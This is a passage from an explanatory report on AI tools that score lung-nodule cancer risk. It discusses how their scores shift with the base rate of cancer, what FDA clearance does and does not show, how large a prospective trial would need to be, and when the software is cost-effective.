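Reader studies also contain far more cancers than ordinary practice. If the DeepFAN readers' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same among 10,000 nodules at the Dutch hospitals' base rate of 1.1%, the results would be:

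| | Cancers flagged, of 110 | Benign nodules flagged, of 9,890 |
|---|---|---|
| Without DeepFAN | 76 | about 3,900 |
| With DeepFAN | 85 | about 2,700 |

Most of the benefit would then be about 1,200 fewer false alarms, although doctors would still flag about 31 benign nodules for every cancer. Doctors who know that cancer is rare would probably flag fewer nodules to begin with, so the real gain would be smaller.

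The effect on reading time depends on when the doctor sees the result. Ewals and colleagues found that software shortened reading by 11% to 30% when radiologists had its results from the start, but lengthened it by 11% to 26% when they first had to read the scan alone. Those studies were about finding nodules. So was a 2026 study of Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, in which 15 radiologists saved an average of 0.76 minutes per scan, according to the US regulator, the FDA (2026). A score for a nodule that the radiologist has already found may save less time, because the doctor still has to weigh it against the patient's history and earlier scans.

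### Ten categories instead of a percentage

Optellum's software shows doctors one of ten categories instead of the network's raw output, a number between 0 and 1. The developers set the boundaries between categories using a dataset in which 10% of nodules were malignant, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA record for RevealAI-Lung, which describes Optellum's software for comparison. Next to the category, the software displays a chart of the cancer rate in each category for a population in which 30% of nodules are malignant. In the network's training data, 8% of nodules were malignant.

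Piskorski and colleagues list a risk for each category, presumably from the same chart. The table compares these risks with the cancers they found in Heidelberg, where 25% of nodules were malignant. The last column gives each risk adjusted with Bayes' theorem from a 30% base rate to the 1.1% rate in the Dutch hospitals.

| Category | Listed risk | Cancers in Heidelberg | Risk at a 1.1% base rate |
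|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.2–0.8% | 0 of 136 | under 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 3 of 42 (7%) | 0.05% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 4 of 51 (8%) | 0.15% |
| 6 | 15% | 6 of 44 (14%) | 0.5% |
| 7 | 34% | 13 of 33 (39%) | 1.3% |
| 8 | 64% | 21 of 45 (47%) | 4.4% |
| 9 | 84% | 19 of 27 (70%) | 12% |
| 10 | 93% | 39 of 44 (89%) | 26% |

The listed risks fit the Heidelberg clinic fairly well, predicting about 114 cancers when there were 105. The largest gap is in category 8, which Piskorski and colleagues counted as high risk although fewer than half of its nodules were cancer. Where the base rate of cancer is 1.1%, a nodule in the same category would have a risk of about 4%, low enough for a repeat scan under both US and British practice.

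Reporting a category therefore avoids giving a percentage that would be wrong in most hospitals. It also removes meaningless distinctions, such as the one between 61% and 63%. In its record for RevealAI-Lung, the FDA (2026) states that neither product's score is a probability of malignancy and that doctors should interpret the scores using a chart of cases with known diagnoses.

But a doctor can't enter a category into the Herder model or compare it directly with a 10% threshold, which falls between categories 5 and 6. Two nodules with almost the same raw output can also fall into neighboring categories, and the listed risk jumps from 34% in category 7 to 64% in category 8. The doctor also has to correct for the base rate, either by judgment or with a calculation like the one in the table. This step is easy to forget when the displayed percentage applies to a population with a 30% cancer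 rate.

RevealAI-Lung's score runs from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.25 looks like a 25% risk, but the label describes it as "a relative risk score, not a percentage cancer risk."

### Charts, heat maps and similar cases

Developers offer several kinds of supporting information to help doctors decide whether to trust a score. One is a separate score for each nodule, which lets the doctor look at that nodule and judge whether the score makes sense. Both Optellum's software and RevealAI-Lung score nodules this way, so a doctor who wants the patient's overall risk has to combine the scores. The reader studies support the usefulness of such scores, but they only compared having a score with having none, so they don't show whether nodule scores help more than patient scores.

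RevealAI-Lung also compares the nodule with past cases, using a histogram of how many benign and malignant nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial received each score. The doctor can see how much the two groups overlap, which a single score doesn't show. However, the cases come from a screening trial, while the FDA cleared the product only for incidental nodules of 6 to 15 mm. The ten radiologists in its reader study improved when they used the product, but that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the histogram.

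Heat maps color the parts of the scan that most influenced the network. Zhu and colleagues used them to explain individual DeepFAN results, such as a hamartoma that the network correctly classified as benign from its smooth edge and fat content. Another of their examples is a benign overgrowth of lung-lining cells with uneven haze and branching vessels nearby, features also seen in cancers. A map that highlights such features can look convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong.

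The doctors in the DeepFAN trial saw only the answer "benign" or "malignant", so their gain of 0.109 in AUC does not show that heat maps help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a third answer for uncertain nodules might make doctors more willing to accept the software's advice, but they did not test this. To test what to display, a study would need to give the same doctors the same scores with and without a chart, a heat map or a set of similar cases. Ewals and colleagues found that only ten of the 17 studies they reviewed described how the results appeared to radiologists, and four of those did so only briefly.

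### What regulators ask for

Most of this software enters the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared Optellum's software in March 2021 as a diagnostic aid for lesions suspicious for cancer. According to Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform*, the company supported its application with a reader study on records from 300 patients. The FDA cleared RevealAI-Lung in January 2026, with Optellum's software as the comparison device.

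According to Innolitics, the main criterion for clearing RevealAI-Lung was that radiologists' AUC improve with the software, and every radiologist had to improve. At a 5% threshold, their average sensitivity rose from 68% to 82% with the software, and their specificity from 34% to 47%. The software also had to separate benign from malignant nodules on its own, and its AUC was above 0.8 in patients from the US, Canada and Britain. None of the listed criteria concerns calibration, which is consistent with the FDA's view that the score is not a probability. Clearance is therefore not evidence that the score is well calibrated.

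The FDA did not clear Optellum's software or RevealAI-Lung for screening scans, although 95% of the nodules used to train Optellum's network came from screening. Median Technologies (2026) announced in February that eyonis LCS had been cleared for screening. The company said it based its application on RELIVE and a second study called REALITY (Median Technologies, 2025).

Some cleared products do not estimate cancer risk. The FDA cleared Synapse Lung Nodule AI in May 2026, but its record rules out using the product to tell benign nodules from malignant ones. In November 2026, Qure.ai announced clearance of qCT Lung for detecting and diagnosing nodules of 4 to 30 mm. Pennic (2026), in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*, reports that it measures diameter and volume and describes texture, spiculation and calcification. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software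 for Lung Nodule*, gives a similar list. Neither article mentions a cancer probability, though a doctor could enter several of these measurements into the Brock model.

European products vary in the same way. In *Commercially available AI products for CT-based lung cancer screening*, Antonissen and colleagues examined 16 products with the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. Nine estimate malignancy risk, five with the Brock model and four with their own scores.

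The researchers found 60 published studies of these products, but none for six of the 16. Of the 60, 70% measured only the software's own accuracy and 25% measured its effect on diagnostic decisions. Only about four (7%) were prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients first and then followed what happened to them. None reported whether patients fared better.

### What a prospective trial would need

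Even Zhu and colleagues' registered clinical trial of DeepFAN used scans that hospitals already had, and they list the lack of a prospective study as a limitation. A stronger design would randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the score, then compare needless operations, delayed diagnoses and deaths between the groups.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the US, 10% to 15% of lung operations for suspected cancer turn out to be for benign disease, according to Godfrey, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted risk stratification of indeterminate pulmonary nodules*. Suppose the score lowered this share from 12% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many operations in each group:

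n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.03² ≈ 1,630

Only a minority of patients with nodules have surgery, so the trial would have to enroll many more people than the number of surgical patients it needs. Detecting a difference in deaths would take even longer. A reader study needs only a few hundred old scans and a dozen doctors.

### When the software is worth its price

Without such a trial, Godfrey and colleagues used a model to estimate the effect on patients. They considered a 60-year-old with an 11 mm incidental nodule, used the doctors' classifications from Kim's study, and assumed that doctors follow US guidelines after classifying the nodule. Godfrey's team included a researcher from Optellum. Medicare pays roughly $600 to $700 for each use of the company's score.

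In a model of a clinic where 65% of nodules are malignant, the software added about 0.03 years of life and $114 in costs per patient. Savings on other care offset most of its $650 price. The cost per year of life gained was $4,485, far below the $100,000 limit the researchers considered acceptable. When they reran the model many times with different inputs, the software met that limit in 71% of runs.

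The cost per year of life rises as cancer becomes rarer, and it exceeds $100,000 when fewer than 5% of nodules are malignant. With a limit of $50,000, the software is worthwhile only when at least 15% of nodules are malignant. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that it is cost-effective in most common settings where at least 5% are malignant.

Many incidental nodules fall short of that. Godfrey and colleagues cite a rate of 3% for incidental nodules overall, 5.5% for those in people who have smoked, and 12% to 15% for those over 1 cm. The Dutch rate was lower, at 1.1%. By this model, the software would pay for itself at nodule clinics and for larger nodules, but not as a routine check on every incidental nodule.

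The result for low base rates may even be too favorable, because the model assumes that doctors behave as they did in the reader study. In the model, doctors working alone put 11% of benign nodules in the high-risk band, which leads to surgery, and doctors using the software put 9% there. Among 10,000 nodules with 110 cancers, doctors would operate on about 1,090 benign nodules without the software and 890 with it. At the model's death rate of 0.83% per operation, avoiding those 200 operations would save between one and two lives, or about 27 years of life.

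The software would also move five or six cancers out of the low-risk band, where treatment would have been delayed. In the model, a delay shortens a cancer patient's life by about 0.7 years on average, so moving these cancers adds only about 4 years of life in total. Most of the benefit at a low base rate therefore comes from sparing patients operations that few doctors would perform in a group where 99% of nodules are harmless. Without the benefit from avoided operations, the $6.5 million spent on scores would come to more than $1.5 million per year of life gained, before any savings on other tests.

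The benefit also depends on how good the doctors already are. In the model, doctors put 47% of cancers in the high-risk band without the software and 60% with it, a slightly larger gain than Kim and colleagues reported (52.6% to 63.1%). If unaided doctors put more than 65% of cancers in that band, the software would no longer be worth its price. Godfrey and colleagues cite another study in which thoracic surgeons and pulmonologists identified cancers more often than the doctors in Kim's study did.
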